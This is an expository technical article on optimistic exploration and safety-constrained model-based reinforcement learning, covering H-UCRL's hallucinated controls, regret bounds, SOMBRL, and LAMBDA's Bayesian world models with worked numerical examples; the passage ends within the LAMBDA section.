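# Optimistic exploration and Bayesian world models for constrained reinforcement learning: H-UCRL, LAMBDA and ActSafe

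## Background: learned models, uncertainty and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robot needs a lot of data to learn this way and can do damage while collecting it. H-UCRL, LAMBDA and ActSafe are three algorithms that address this problem, all from Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich and its collaborators. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) introduced H-UCRL, a method for bold exploration. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which added safety constraints and camera input. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) aims to satisfy the safety constraints during learning as well.

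### The model-based loop

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a robot arm, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. The surroundings respond according to

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + w_t,$$

where the dynamics $f$ are unknown and $w_t$ is random noise. Learning runs over $N$ episodes of $T$ steps each, with a reset to a starting state in between. The measure of a policy is its expected total reward in one episode, $J_r(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\big]$.

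Many algorithms, called model-free methods, never estimate $f$. They adjust the policy directly from observed rewards and typically need a great many episodes. This hardly matters in a simulator, and *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, 2022) points out that the field's famous successes, from Atari games to the control of fusion reactors, relied on simulators. It contrasts these with a car that has to learn to brake, where each trial costs money and some end in a collision.

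Model-based reinforcement learning uses extra computation to reduce the number of trials on the real system. In episode $n$ the agent runs its current policy $\pi_n$ on the real system and stores every transition (a state, the action taken and the next state). It fits a statistical model of $f$ to all the transitions so far. Then it simulates as many episodes in the model as it needs, improves the policy on those, and runs the improved policy in episode $n+1$. Fewer real trials also mean less supervision where a person has to supervise the training, which As and colleagues give as a safety argument for this approach.

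Because the planner in this loop searches for high predicted reward, it will sometimes find plans whose reward the model overestimates. Predictions are therefore of limited use without a measure of how far to trust them.

### Uncertainty and calibrated models

Such a prediction combines two kinds of uncertainty, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) separates with a thought experiment. If the same experiment is run twice from the same state, the trajectories will differ because of the noise $w_t$. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more data do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing $f$, and it shrinks as data come in. To learn, an agent should therefore explore where epistemic uncertainty is high, since it learns little where the uncertainty is only aleatoric.

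After $n$ episodes the model supplies a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The model is calibrated if there are numbers $\beta_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } n,$$

separately for each coordinate of the state. The demanding word is "all". The error bands have to hold jointly, in every episode and everywhere, including in regions that the agent has never visited. All the dynamics that fit inside the bands make up the set of plausible models:

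$$\mathcal{M}_n = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s,a\}.$$

With $\beta_n=0$ only the average prediction is plausible, and with a very large $\beta_n$ almost anything is.

Most of the theory in this line of work assumes calibration, meaning that the true $f$ lies in $\mathcal{M}_n$ with high probability. If $f$ is in the set, then for any policy the highest return over the set is at least the true return, and the highest cost over the set is at least the true cost. Optimistic exploration relies on the return bound, and pessimistic safety constraints rely on the cost bound. If the bands are too narrow, both bounds can fail.

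Where do $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from? One source is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. It starts from a kernel $k(z,z')$, which fixes how strongly the values of $f$ at two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ go together. The rest is a closed formula for each coordinate of the state:

$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

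Here $y$ contains the observed outcomes, $k_n(z)$ the kernel values between $z$ and the data, and $K_n$ the kernel values among the data, while $\lambda$ accounts for noise. The first term of $\sigma_n^2$ is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the amount by which nearby data reduce it.

For Gaussian processes calibration is a theorem, under assumptions. In the version that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use, the bands hold with

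$$\beta_m = B + 4R\sqrt{\gamma_m + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $m$ counts measurements, $R$ bounds the noise, and $\gamma_m$ is the most information that $m$ measurements could yield about the function. $B$ bounds the function's complexity as the kernel measures it (formally, its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space). The user has to supply both the kernel and $B$ beforehand, and a wrong choice voids the theorem. The bands are also wide. In their own experiment Berkenkamp and colleagues simply set $\beta=2$, which gives up the joint guarantee over all states for a weaker one that holds state by state.

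Gaussian processes work well with little data, but neural networks scale better to many dimensions and large datasets. The usual way to get $\sigma$ from networks is to train an ensemble. Curi trains several networks on the same transitions and gives each transition a random weight that differs from network to network. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and tend to differ more elsewhere. The average of the predictions serves as $\mu$ and their spread as $\sigma$. If each network also outputs a variance, the average of these variances estimates the aleatoric noise.

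No theorem guarantees that the spread is wide enough, since all the networks can make the same error. The standard correction is to check how often real outcomes in held-out transitions fall within the predicted ranges, then rescale $\sigma$ by the factor that best matches the observed frequencies to the predicted ones. This check is useful, but it is most informative about the kinds of states in the held-out data. The definition of calibration covers every state and action, so calibration remains an assumption for ensembles.

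### Greedy planning, Thompson sampling and optimism

Given a model with uncertainty, which policy should the agent run next? Curi and colleagues sort the answers available by 2020 into three families. The most common in practice was greedy planning, which maximizes the average return over everything the model considers possible:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde f}\,\big[J_r(\pi,\tilde f)\big].$$

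Well-known algorithms such as PILCO, which uses Gaussian processes, and PETS, which uses ensembles, plan by averaging over plausible models. Averaging is convenient for planning but poor for exploration. An untried manoeuvre might earn a high reward under a few plausible models and none under the rest, while its effort is penalised under all of them. Its average return can then be lower than that of doing nothing, so the agent never tries it and never learns whether it works. Such greedy planning is provably good enough only in special cases, such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

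Thompson sampling draws a single model $\tilde f_n$ from the posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data, and plans as if that model were true. Occasionally the manoeuvre is worthwhile in the sampled model, so the agent tries it. Planning is no harder than before because the agent still uses just one model. Sampling is harder because each sample is an entire function over a continuous space, and nobody had a tractable way to draw one exactly from a Gaussian process. Curi and colleagues also cite evidence that approximate samples can vary too little, which limits exploration.

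Optimism picks the policy with the best return that any plausible model allows:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi \ \max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal{M}_n} J_r(\pi,\tilde f).$$

If the hopeful model is right, the agent collects the reward. If it is wrong, the failed attempt produces data from just the region where the model was too hopeful, and the bands there tighten. Theorists measure the price of such attempts by cumulative regret, the reward lost over all episodes against the best policy $\pi^*$:

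$$R_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[J_r(\pi^*,f)-J_r(\pi_n,f)\big].$$

If $R_N$ grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per episode goes to zero. Jaksch and colleagues showed in 2010 that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, their optimistic algorithm UCRL has regret of order $\sqrt{N}$, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

In a finite problem the optimistic model is a table of numbers, but with continuous states it is a function. The search has to choose that function's value inside the band at each of infinitely many state-action pairs, and choose the policy at the same time. The difficulty plausibly comes from the return. The state at step $t$ is the result of applying $\tilde f$ repeatedly, so $J_r$ depends on $\tilde f$ in a complicated way, with many local optima. Curi instead attributes the difficulty to the set $\mathcal{M}_n$ not being convex, but that seems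 slightly off for the set as defined above, since a mixture of two functions that stay inside the bands also stays inside them. The planners of the time needed a model as input and could not choose one. Chowdhury and Gopalan analysed an optimistic algorithm for Gaussian process models in 2019, but noted that nobody could implement it. A heuristic that Moldovan and colleagues had proposed in 2015 could run, but it needed a lot of computation and dealt with deterministic systems.

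### What a safety constraint promises

None of this yet involves safety. One could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but then the designer has to guess how many metres of progress a collision is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward there is a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$, for instance 1 for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle, and a budget $d$:

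$$\max_\pi \ J_r(\pi,f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

A problem can have several such costs, each with its own budget.

The constraint bounds the average total cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed the bound. With episodes of 1,000 steps and $d=25$, a policy satisfies the constraint if it touches obstacles in 25 steps of every episode, or if it avoids them in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth in contact. For a cost that only flags harmful states, As and colleagues interpret the constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting them. This is correct for the average step, where the bound is $d/T$, or 2.5 percent here. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode contains any harmful step is also at most $d$, but this bound is informative only when $d$ is below 1. Berkenkamp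 notes that a system can be safe in expectation and still violate its constraints frequently, and lists stricter criteria, such as safety with high probability or in the worst case. LAMBDA and ActSafe both constrain the expected total instead.

It also matters when the constraint has to hold. As and colleagues observe that most earlier algorithms for large CMDPs came with evidence that they eventually converge to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The policies run before convergence may violate it any number of times. A safe final policy may be enough for an agent that trains in a simulator before deployment, but an agent that trains on the real machine needs safe exploration, meaning $J_c(\pi_n,f)\le d$ for every episode $n=1,\dots,N$.

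Safe exploration requires some prior knowledge, because without it the first action could be harmful. The agent therefore needs a safe seed, a policy or set of policies known to be safe before learning begins, even if it performs terribly. Berkenkamp gives the example of a car that has to get round a track quickly and starts with a policy of standing still or creeping along the middle of the lane. From there, the agent has to expand the set of policies it knows to be safe, so it explores to learn about safety as well as reward. To establish that a fast line through a bend is safe, it may first have to practise recovering from a skid, which a purely reward-seeking explorer would have no reason to try because it earns no reward.

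### Safe learning in the group before 2020

Krause and his collaborators had for some years been developing methods that start from points known to be safe and expand outward. SafeOpt, published in 2015 by Sui and colleagues, including Krause, uses a Gaussian process to predict a controller's performance from its tuning parameters $\theta$, without modelling the dynamics. It counts a parameter setting as safe if the lower end of the error band on its performance lies above a required minimum. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those on the edge that might enlarge the safe set, and tests whichever is most uncertain. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended the method to several constraints separate from performance, since an aggressive controller can track its target well on average and still overshoot.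 They used it to tune the control laws of a real quadrotor in flight, testing only settings that were safe with high probability.

The method does not scale well because it has to keep track of the safe set explicitly. A PID controller, the standard type in industry, has three constants, so ten candidate values for each give 1,000 settings to track. With ten values per weight, a neural network with 1,000 weights has $10^{1000}$ settings. For this reason, As and colleagues describe methods of this type as confined to policies with few parameters.

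The 2017 work by Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided that limit. It learns a model of the dynamics and tracks a safe region of states, so the policy can be a neural network. Safety here means stability, so from anywhere in the region, the system must stay inside and eventually return to its target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function $v$, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step within the region lowers $v$, the system cannot leave. The algorithm checks that $v$ decreases even in the worst case inside the model's error bands, collects data where the model is least certain within the region, and enlarges the region as the bands shrink. It was tested on balancing a simulated pendulum upright, starting from a policy designed for a lighter pendulum without friction. After 50 data points, the safe region had grown, and a network with two layers of 32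 neurons controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy had. The pendulum never fell during learning.

But the check runs over a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. A pendulum has two dimensions, its angle and speed, while a robot arm with seven joints has fourteen. The exploration rule also assumes that the agent can take a measurement at any state it picks within the safe region, which is why As and colleagues say the method needs a simulator and does not carry over to ordinary learning in episodes.

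## Optimistic exploration made practical: H-UCRL, 2020

H-UCRL (Hallucinated Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning) makes the optimistic search over policies and plausible models practical by turning the choice of model into a choice of actions. Curi and colleagues could then use a greedy planner for the whole problem.

### Hallucinated controls

In each coordinate, a plausible model differs from the mean prediction $\mu_n$ by some fraction $\eta$ of the error band's half-width $\beta_n\sigma_n$. Any plausible model therefore has the form

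$$\tilde f(s,a)=\mu_n(s,a)+\beta_n\,\Sigma_n(s,a)\,\eta(s,a), \qquad \eta(s,a)\in[-1,1]^p.$$

Here $p$ is the number of state dimensions and $\Sigma_n$ is a diagonal matrix with the uncertainties $\sigma_n$ as its entries. With $\eta=0$ the model is the mean, and with $\eta=\pm1$ it runs along the edges of the band. Conversely, every function $\eta$ with values in this range gives a plausible model, so the optimistic problem becomes

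$$\pi_n=\arg\max_\pi\ \max_{\eta}\ J_r\big(\pi,\ \mu_n+\beta_n\Sigma_n\eta\big).$$

If the model is calibrated, one choice of $\eta$ reproduces the true dynamics exactly.

This change of variables helps because, under a deterministic policy $a=\pi(s)$, $\eta(s,\pi(s))$ depends only on the state. We can therefore treat $\eta$ as a second policy that maps states to bounded numbers, and planners already know how to optimize policies. The simulated agent now has $q+p$ controls. The $q$ real ones feed into the dynamics, and the $p$ "hallucinated" ones move the next state within the error band. Using the hallucinated controls carries no penalty, and their effect grows with the model's uncertainty. A planner that greedily maximizes return in this enlarged system solves the optimistic problem. On the real system, the agent executes only $a$. Curi notes that if the reward function is also unknown,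 one more hallucinated control covers it.

An arbitrary $\eta$ could jump between nearby states, which a neural network cannot represent. Curi and colleagues prove that continuous functions are enough as long as $\sigma_n$ stays above zero. The required $\eta$ can get rougher as $\sigma_n$ shrinks, but it then has less influence on the simulation.

The model only has to be calibrated for predictions one step ahead. The planner picks a next state inside the band, looks up the band at that state, and repeats. It never has to compute how uncertainty spreads over a whole episode, which is hard for nonlinear models. However, the imagined and real trajectories separate after the first step, and from then on the real state may lie outside the band around the imagined one.

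### A two-step example

Suppose an agent starts at $s=0$ and has two steps. The mean model is $s'=s+0.2a$ with $|a|\le 1$, and the half-width $\beta\sigma$ is 0.3 everywhere. Each action incurs a penalty of $0.1|a|$, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its final state is at least 1.0.

A planner that uses the mean model cannot get past 0.4. Since it cannot reach the goal and every movement lowers its return, it stays still and gets a return of 0.

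The optimist plans with $s'=s+0.2a+0.3\eta$. Setting $a=1$ and $\eta=1$ at both steps takes it from 0 to 0.5 to 1.0, for a return of $1-0.2=0.8$, so it executes $a=1$ twice. If the real system moves by 0.5 each time, the agent collects the 0.8, which the other planner would never have discovered. If the mean model is right, the agent ends at 0.4 with a return of $-0.2$, but it now has data on what a full action does. Suppose these data shrink $\beta\sigma$ to 0.1 around the same mean. The most optimistic plan then reaches only 0.6, so the optimist stays still as well.

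### Planning offline and online

H-UCRL can use either of two common kinds of planner, and Curi and colleagues combine them. Offline policy search trains a neural-network policy on simulated episodes. The finished network responds quickly, but the model's errors compound over a long simulation and the network learns from them. Online planning, also called model predictive control, computes a new short plan from the system's actual state at every step. Errors have less time to build up, but the computation is slow and the plan ends after a few steps. The combined algorithm repeats four steps:

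1. It updates the model with the transitions from the last episode.
2. It trains one network for $\pi$ and one for $\eta$ on simulated episodes, along with a critic, a network that estimates the return still to come from a given state.
3. At each step of the next real episode, it samples many short sequences of real and hallucinated actions around the two networks' suggestions. It simulates them, scores each by its reward plus the critic's estimate for its last state, and samples again around the best.
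4. It executes the first real action of the winning sequence, discards the hallucinated one and plans again from the state that follows.

The networks give the online search a good starting point, and the critic accounts for reward after the short plan ends. Curi and colleagues still describe online planning as too slow for real-time use, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

### The regret bound

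The proof that H-UCRL eventually performs as well as the best policy starts from optimism. With a calibrated model, the imagined return is at least the best return that any policy can achieve on the real system. The regret of one episode is therefore at most the gap between what the agent imagined and what it got:

$$J_r(\pi^*,f)-J_r(\pi_n,f)\ \le\ J_r(\pi_n,\tilde f_n)-J_r(\pi_n,f).$$

When the mean model is right in the two-step example, the regret is 0.2 and the gap is $0.8-(-0.2)=1.0$.

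The gap depends on how far the imagined trajectory drifts from the real one. A single step can separate them by up to $2\beta\sigma$, because the true and the imagined dynamics can lie on opposite sides of the mean. Each later step then multiplies the existing separation by a factor of up to about $L_f+2\beta L_\sigma$ (leaving out the smoothness of the policy). $L_f$ bounds how strongly the true dynamics amplify a small difference between states, and $L_\sigma$ bounds how quickly the uncertainty changes from one state to its neighbours. The proof expresses all this through $\sigma$ at the states the agent really visited. Those are the states where it collects data, so large errors there cannot persist. Adding up over $N$ episodes gives, with high probability,

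$$R_N\le\mathcal{O}\Big(L_\sigma^{T}\,\beta_N^{T}\,\sqrt{N\,T^3\,I_N}\Big), \qquad I_N=\max_{\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D_n}\|\sigma_{n-1}(s,a)\|^2.$$

$I_N$ is the largest total squared uncertainty that the agent could encounter in $N$ episodes if the data were as unhelpful as possible. It grows slowly for a model that generalizes well, but in proportion to $N$ for a model that learns nothing, which makes the bound linear in $N$ and therefore useless. The factor $\sqrt N$ comes from summing over episodes, and $T^3$ comes from separations that accumulate within an episode and affect the reward at every later step. The factor $L_\sigma^T\beta_N^T$ comes from the repeated amplification of these separations.

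The bound is sublinear if $\beta_N^T\sqrt{I_N}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$. Nobody can establish this for neural networks in general. For a Gaussian process with the common squared exponential kernel, both $\beta_N$ and $I_N$ grow only like powers of $\log N$, so the bound is sublinear for any fixed $T$. With a Matérn kernel, which models rougher functions, the information $\gamma_N$ can grow like a power of $N$. Since $\beta_N$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$, the bound is then sublinear only if the exponent of that power is below $1/(T+1)$.

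The bound grows exponentially with $T$. For episodes of 400 steps, even without the constants, the squared exponential bound only drops below $N$ after more than $10^{1000}$ episodes. The theorem shows that the agent cannot stay stuck forever, but it doesn't explain why the algorithm learns within tens of episodes. Curi and colleagues attribute this exponential factor to making the algorithm practical. The imagined model can jump anywhere inside its band, so it can be much less smooth than the true dynamics. If $L_f$ were known and the planner considered only models that smooth, the factor would shrink to about $\sqrt{L_f\beta_N}$, but $L_f$ is usually unknown.

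### Experiments: when optimism helps

Every task in the experiments rewards good states and charges for effort:

$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{state}}(s)-\rho\,c_{\text{action}}(a).$$

The larger the action penalty $\rho$, the more reward an agent risks losing by trying something new. Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and Thompson sampling, using five-network ensembles and five random seeds. Their greedy planner drew each next state using the ensemble's overall mean and spread. Their version of Thompson sampling picked one network at the start of each episode and planned only with that network.

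The first task is a pendulum that hangs down at the start and earns reward only when it is nearly upright and nearly still. The agent has to swing it back and forth to get there, and the early pushes earn no reward. With no action penalty ($\rho=0$), all three methods learned the swing-up, because random pushes carry no penalty and eventually one sequence works. With $\rho=0.1$, greedy planning found the swing-up only sometimes. With $\rho=0.2$, only H-UCRL found it, and it already planned an imagined trajectory to the top in the first episode. The result was the same when Gaussian processes replaced the ensembles. On a related task, swinging up a pole on a cart, H-UCRL needed five episodes at a penalty of 0.2, while Thompson sampling succeeded in one run, after episode 35.

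The next two tasks used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In Reacher the hand has to move to a target, and in Pusher it has to push an object to one. After 50 episodes all strategies, optimistic or not, had done equally well at every penalty. The reward in these tasks falls off with the squared distance from the goal, so the arm gets useful feedback wherever it is. To test whether this was the reason, Curi and colleagues kept the same arm but made the reward noticeable only near the target. H-UCRL did best on this Sparse-Reacher task, especially at larger penalties. This is probably the most informative comparison of the set, because only the reward changed.

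The last task, Half-Cheetah, has a simulated runner with 17 state dimensions and six action dimensions, and its episodes last 1,000 steps. Over 250 episodes, H-UCRL learned faster than the others at every penalty, including zero, and led by a wide margin at a penalty of 1. The lead at zero penalty suggests that optimism can also help when the difficulty is coordinating many joints.

### Why Thompson sampling did worse

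In theory Thompson sampling also explores well, so its failures surprised Curi and colleagues, who examined possible causes on the pendulum. The agent's simulated and real returns were both low, whereas exploiting errors in the sampled network would have made the simulated returns high. The five networks had not converged on the same predictions either, since their disagreement one step ahead did not shrink. Larger ensembles hardly helped. With $\rho=0.1$, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 networks each found the swing-up in one run out of five, and with $\rho=0.2$ none did. Training all the networks on identically weighted data changed little. Thompson sampling also failed with two approximations of a Gaussian process whenever there was a penalty, although optimistic planning worked with both.

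After the first episode, the optimistic planner could already find a swing-up within the error bands of the ensemble that H-UCRL had trained. But when Curi and colleagues optimized a separate policy for each of the ensemble's five networks, none of the policies earned any reward, even in simulation. After ten episodes, at least one network allowed a swing-up with $\rho=0.1$, but none did with $\rho=0.2$.

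The paper's explanation is that one network may predict favourable outcomes in one region and another network in the next. Thompson sampling must use a single network for the whole episode, while H-UCRL can take the most favourable prediction within the confidence band at every step. If $B$ networks cover the possibilities for one step, covering $T$ steps would take $B^T$ networks, which is almost ten million for five networks and ten steps. The experiments fit this explanation well, but they test only approximate Thompson sampling. A drawback of choosing anew at each step is that H-UCRL can combine lucky outcomes into a sequence that no realistic model would produce. This freedom also causes the exponential factor in its regret bound.

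### Too many controls: the objection and SOMBRL

The main practical objection to H-UCRL concerns the hallucinated controls themselves, since there is one for every state dimension. A simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions and 21 actions needs 88 inputs instead of 21, and with camera images the state is larger still. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, a later paper from the same group, call this prohibitive in high-dimensional problems. Their algorithm has no hallucinated controls. It plans on the mean model and adds the epistemic uncertainty to the reward:

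$$\pi_n=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_n\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big], \qquad s_{t+1}=\mu_n(s_t,a_t)+w_t.$$

Any planner can handle this, because only the reward has changed. It may look like a heuristic, but for a large enough $\lambda_n$ the sum is still an optimistic estimate. To see why, replace the true dynamics by the mean model one step at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by an amount proportional to $\beta_n\sigma_n$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the next state is blurred anyway, so a shift that is small compared with $\sigma_w$ barely changes the distribution of what follows. The expected loss from one replacement is at most a constant times $T\beta_n\|\sigma_n\|/\sigma_w$, as the remaining return cannot exceed $T$ times the maximum reward. Setting $\lambda_n$ to that constant times $T\beta_n/\sigma_w$ gives, for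 every policy,

$$J_r(\pi,f)\ \le\ J_r(\pi,\mu_n)+\lambda_n\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big].$$

Since $\pi_n$ maximizes the right-hand side, its value there is at least the true return of the best policy.

This kind of optimism is less selective than H-UCRL's because it adds a bonus for uncertainty whether or not that uncertainty could lead to reward. In the two-step example, $\sigma$ is the same everywhere, so every plan gets the same bonus and the agent starts by staying still. The data it collects then reduce the uncertainty about staying still, and moving becomes the better plan if $\lambda_n$ is large enough for the extra bonus to exceed the action cost.

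For Gaussian noise, Sukhija and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $T^3\gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt N$, which is polynomial in the horizon. By their account, a bound that Kakade and colleagues proved in 2020 is better by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_N}$. That analysis, however, assumes an exact solver for the optimistic planning problem, and Kakade and colleagues used Thompson sampling in their experiments. The fairest comparison with Curi and colleagues is under their broader assumption of sub-Gaussian noise, which includes any bounded noise with mean zero. There H-UCRL's regret grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_N^T N}$ and SOMBRL's like $\gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt N$, so $T$ no longer appears in the exponent of $\gamma_N$. The bound still depends exponentially on the horizon, though, because in this setting $\lambda_n$ contains a smoothness constant to the power $T-1$. The proof also replaces the mean model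 with a smoother function close to it.

In practice, both algorithms need tuning, because users set $\beta$ and $\lambda$ by hand or with an automatic rule instead of the formulas in the proofs. With Gaussian process models, H-UCRL took 90 minutes on a pendulum task and SOMBRL took 30. On a task where a weak car must climb a hill, H-UCRL took 31.5 minutes and SOMBRL took 13.8. SOMBRL also earned more reward, which Sukhija and colleagues attribute to H-UCRL's planning problem being hard to solve well. With neural networks, SOMBRL learned the humanoid tasks. Sukhija and colleagues also added the bonus to Dreamer, a method that learns a world model from camera images, which increased computing time by about 10 percent. The combination mostly matched plain Dreamer and did much better on some tasks with sparse rewards or action costs. On a few others it learned more slowly, probably because $\lambda$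 was too large.

Sukhija and colleagues also tested optimism on hardware. A remote-controlled car had to drift into a parking position and earned a reward only close to the target. The greedy baseline, which used the same kind of learned model with built-in knowledge of physics, succeeded in one of five attempts. In the other four, it ended up staying at the start, like the mean-model planner in the two-step example. With the uncertainty bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first ten, after which the car planned greedily.

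## Adding constraints and camera input: LAMBDA, 2022

H-UCRL uses only the favourable side of the model's error bands. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the unfavourable side to use as well. Their example is a car that learns to brake and later meets an icy road. They model such disturbances as an adversary with its own policy $\bar\pi$, and their algorithm, RH-UCRL, chooses both policies in every episode:

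$$\pi_n=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal M_n}J_r(\pi,\bar\pi,\tilde f),\qquad \bar\pi_n=\arg\min_{\bar\pi}\min_{\tilde f\in\mathcal M_n}J_r(\pi_n,\bar\pi,\tilde f).$$

In RH-UCRL, the agent plans against the strongest adversary but under the most favourable plausible model. The adversary then picks the disturbance that could hurt this plan most under the least favourable plausible model. If the adversary has only one policy to choose from, the algorithm reduces to H-UCRL. In the robustness test, each finished policy was frozen and a new adversary trained against it for 200 episodes. On the task of keeping a pendulum upright, only RH-UCRL's policy withstood its new adversary.

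This protects the final policy's reward against disturbances, but RH-UCRL has no separate cost and no budget. It also has to run the adversary on the real system during training, so the car would have to practise on bad surfaces.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

LAMBDA (short for Lagrangian Model-Based Agent) applies the pessimism to the constraint of a CMDP instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal M_n}J_r(\pi,\tilde f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal M_n}J_c(\pi,\tilde f)\le d.$$

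Both inner problems are maximizations, but maximizing the return gives an optimistic estimate, while maximizing the cost gives a pessimistic one. As and colleagues call these maximizations intractable. RH-UCRL handled its optimistic and pessimistic estimates with two sets of hallucinated controls, each with one control per state dimension. LAMBDA instead samples a handful of models at random and uses the highest return and the highest cost among them.

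### A world model from camera images

The agent's only input is a colour image of 64×64 pixels from the robot's point of view. That is 12,288 numbers, and they still leave out whatever is behind the robot. LAMBDA therefore learns a recurrent state-space model, a type of world model that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. It keeps a compact latent state $s_t$ that summarizes the images and actions so far. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Another corrects this prediction once the new image $o_t$ arrives. Further networks, called decoders, recover the image, the reward and the cost from the latent state. Apart from weights on the individual terms, training minimizes

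$$\sum_t\Big[-\log p(o_t|s_t)-\log p(r_t|s_t)-\log p(c_t|s_t)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

The first three terms force the latent state to contain the information the decoders need. The last term measures the gap between the corrected state $q$ and the uncorrected prediction $p$. As this gap shrinks, the model gets better at predicting without the camera, so the planner can simulate in latent states without generating images.

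A single trained network doesn't provide an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. LAMBDA gets one using SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues proposed in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). Gradient descent on random batches of data keeps changing the weights even after the loss has levelled off. SWAG records the weights along this path and fits a Gaussian to them. LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from this Gaussian, each of which defines a full world model.

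SWAG needs only one training run, while an ensemble of five networks needs five. Maddox and colleagues found it competitive with popular alternatives on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. But SWAG samples all its models from the neighbourhood of one solution, so they may agree where separately trained networks would differ. As with ensembles, no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the models' spread.

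### From five models to one policy update

LAMBDA starts from latent states in its stored experience and simulates the current policy over a short horizon in each of the five models. One critic estimates the reward that would follow the last simulated step, and another estimates the cost. LAMBDA uses the highest of the five returns as the optimistic estimate $\hat J_r$ and the highest of the five costs as the pessimistic estimate $\hat J_c$.

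This optimism is weaker than H-UCRL's. LAMBDA uses a single sampled model for each simulated trajectory, so it can miss plans for the same reason Thompson sampling missed the pendulum's swing-up.

For the constraint LAMBDA uses the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimization method that replaces the constraint with a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Let $\Delta_k=\hat J_c-d$ be the predicted overrun at update $k$, $\xi_k$ the current weight (the multiplier) and $\kappa_k$ a positive number that grows slowly. The penalty is $\xi_k\Delta_k+\tfrac{\kappa_k}{2}\Delta_k^2$ as long as $\xi_k+\kappa_k\Delta_k$ is at least zero, and constant otherwise. Its slope with respect to cost is exactly the next multiplier, so the whole scheme comes down to

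$$\xi_{k+1}=\max(0,\ \xi_k+\kappa_k\Delta_k),\qquad \text{policy gradient}=\nabla\hat J_r-\xi_{k+1}\nabla\hat J_c.$$

While the predicted cost is over budget, the multiplier rises and the policy gives up more reward to reduce cost. Once the prediction is under budget, the multiplier falls and can reach zero.

LAMBDA computes the gradients directly from the world model, which consists of neural networks. It can therefore calculate how a small change in one action would alter the later latent states, rewards and costs, and it adjusts the policy network accordingly. A model-free method has to estimate this effect from many noisy trials.

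### A worked example

Suppose the budget is $d=25$ and the five sampled models make these predictions for one policy:

| | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Model 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Model 5 | 11 | 24 |
| LAMBDA's estimates | 15 | 27 |
| Averages | 11.4 | 22.2 |

LAMBDA estimates that the policy exceeds the constraint limit by 2. With $\xi_k=0.5$ and $\kappa_k=0.1$, the multiplier rises to 0.7. A planner that averages estimates that the same policy is 2.8 below the limit, so it treats the constraint as satisfied and the multiplier falls to 0.22.

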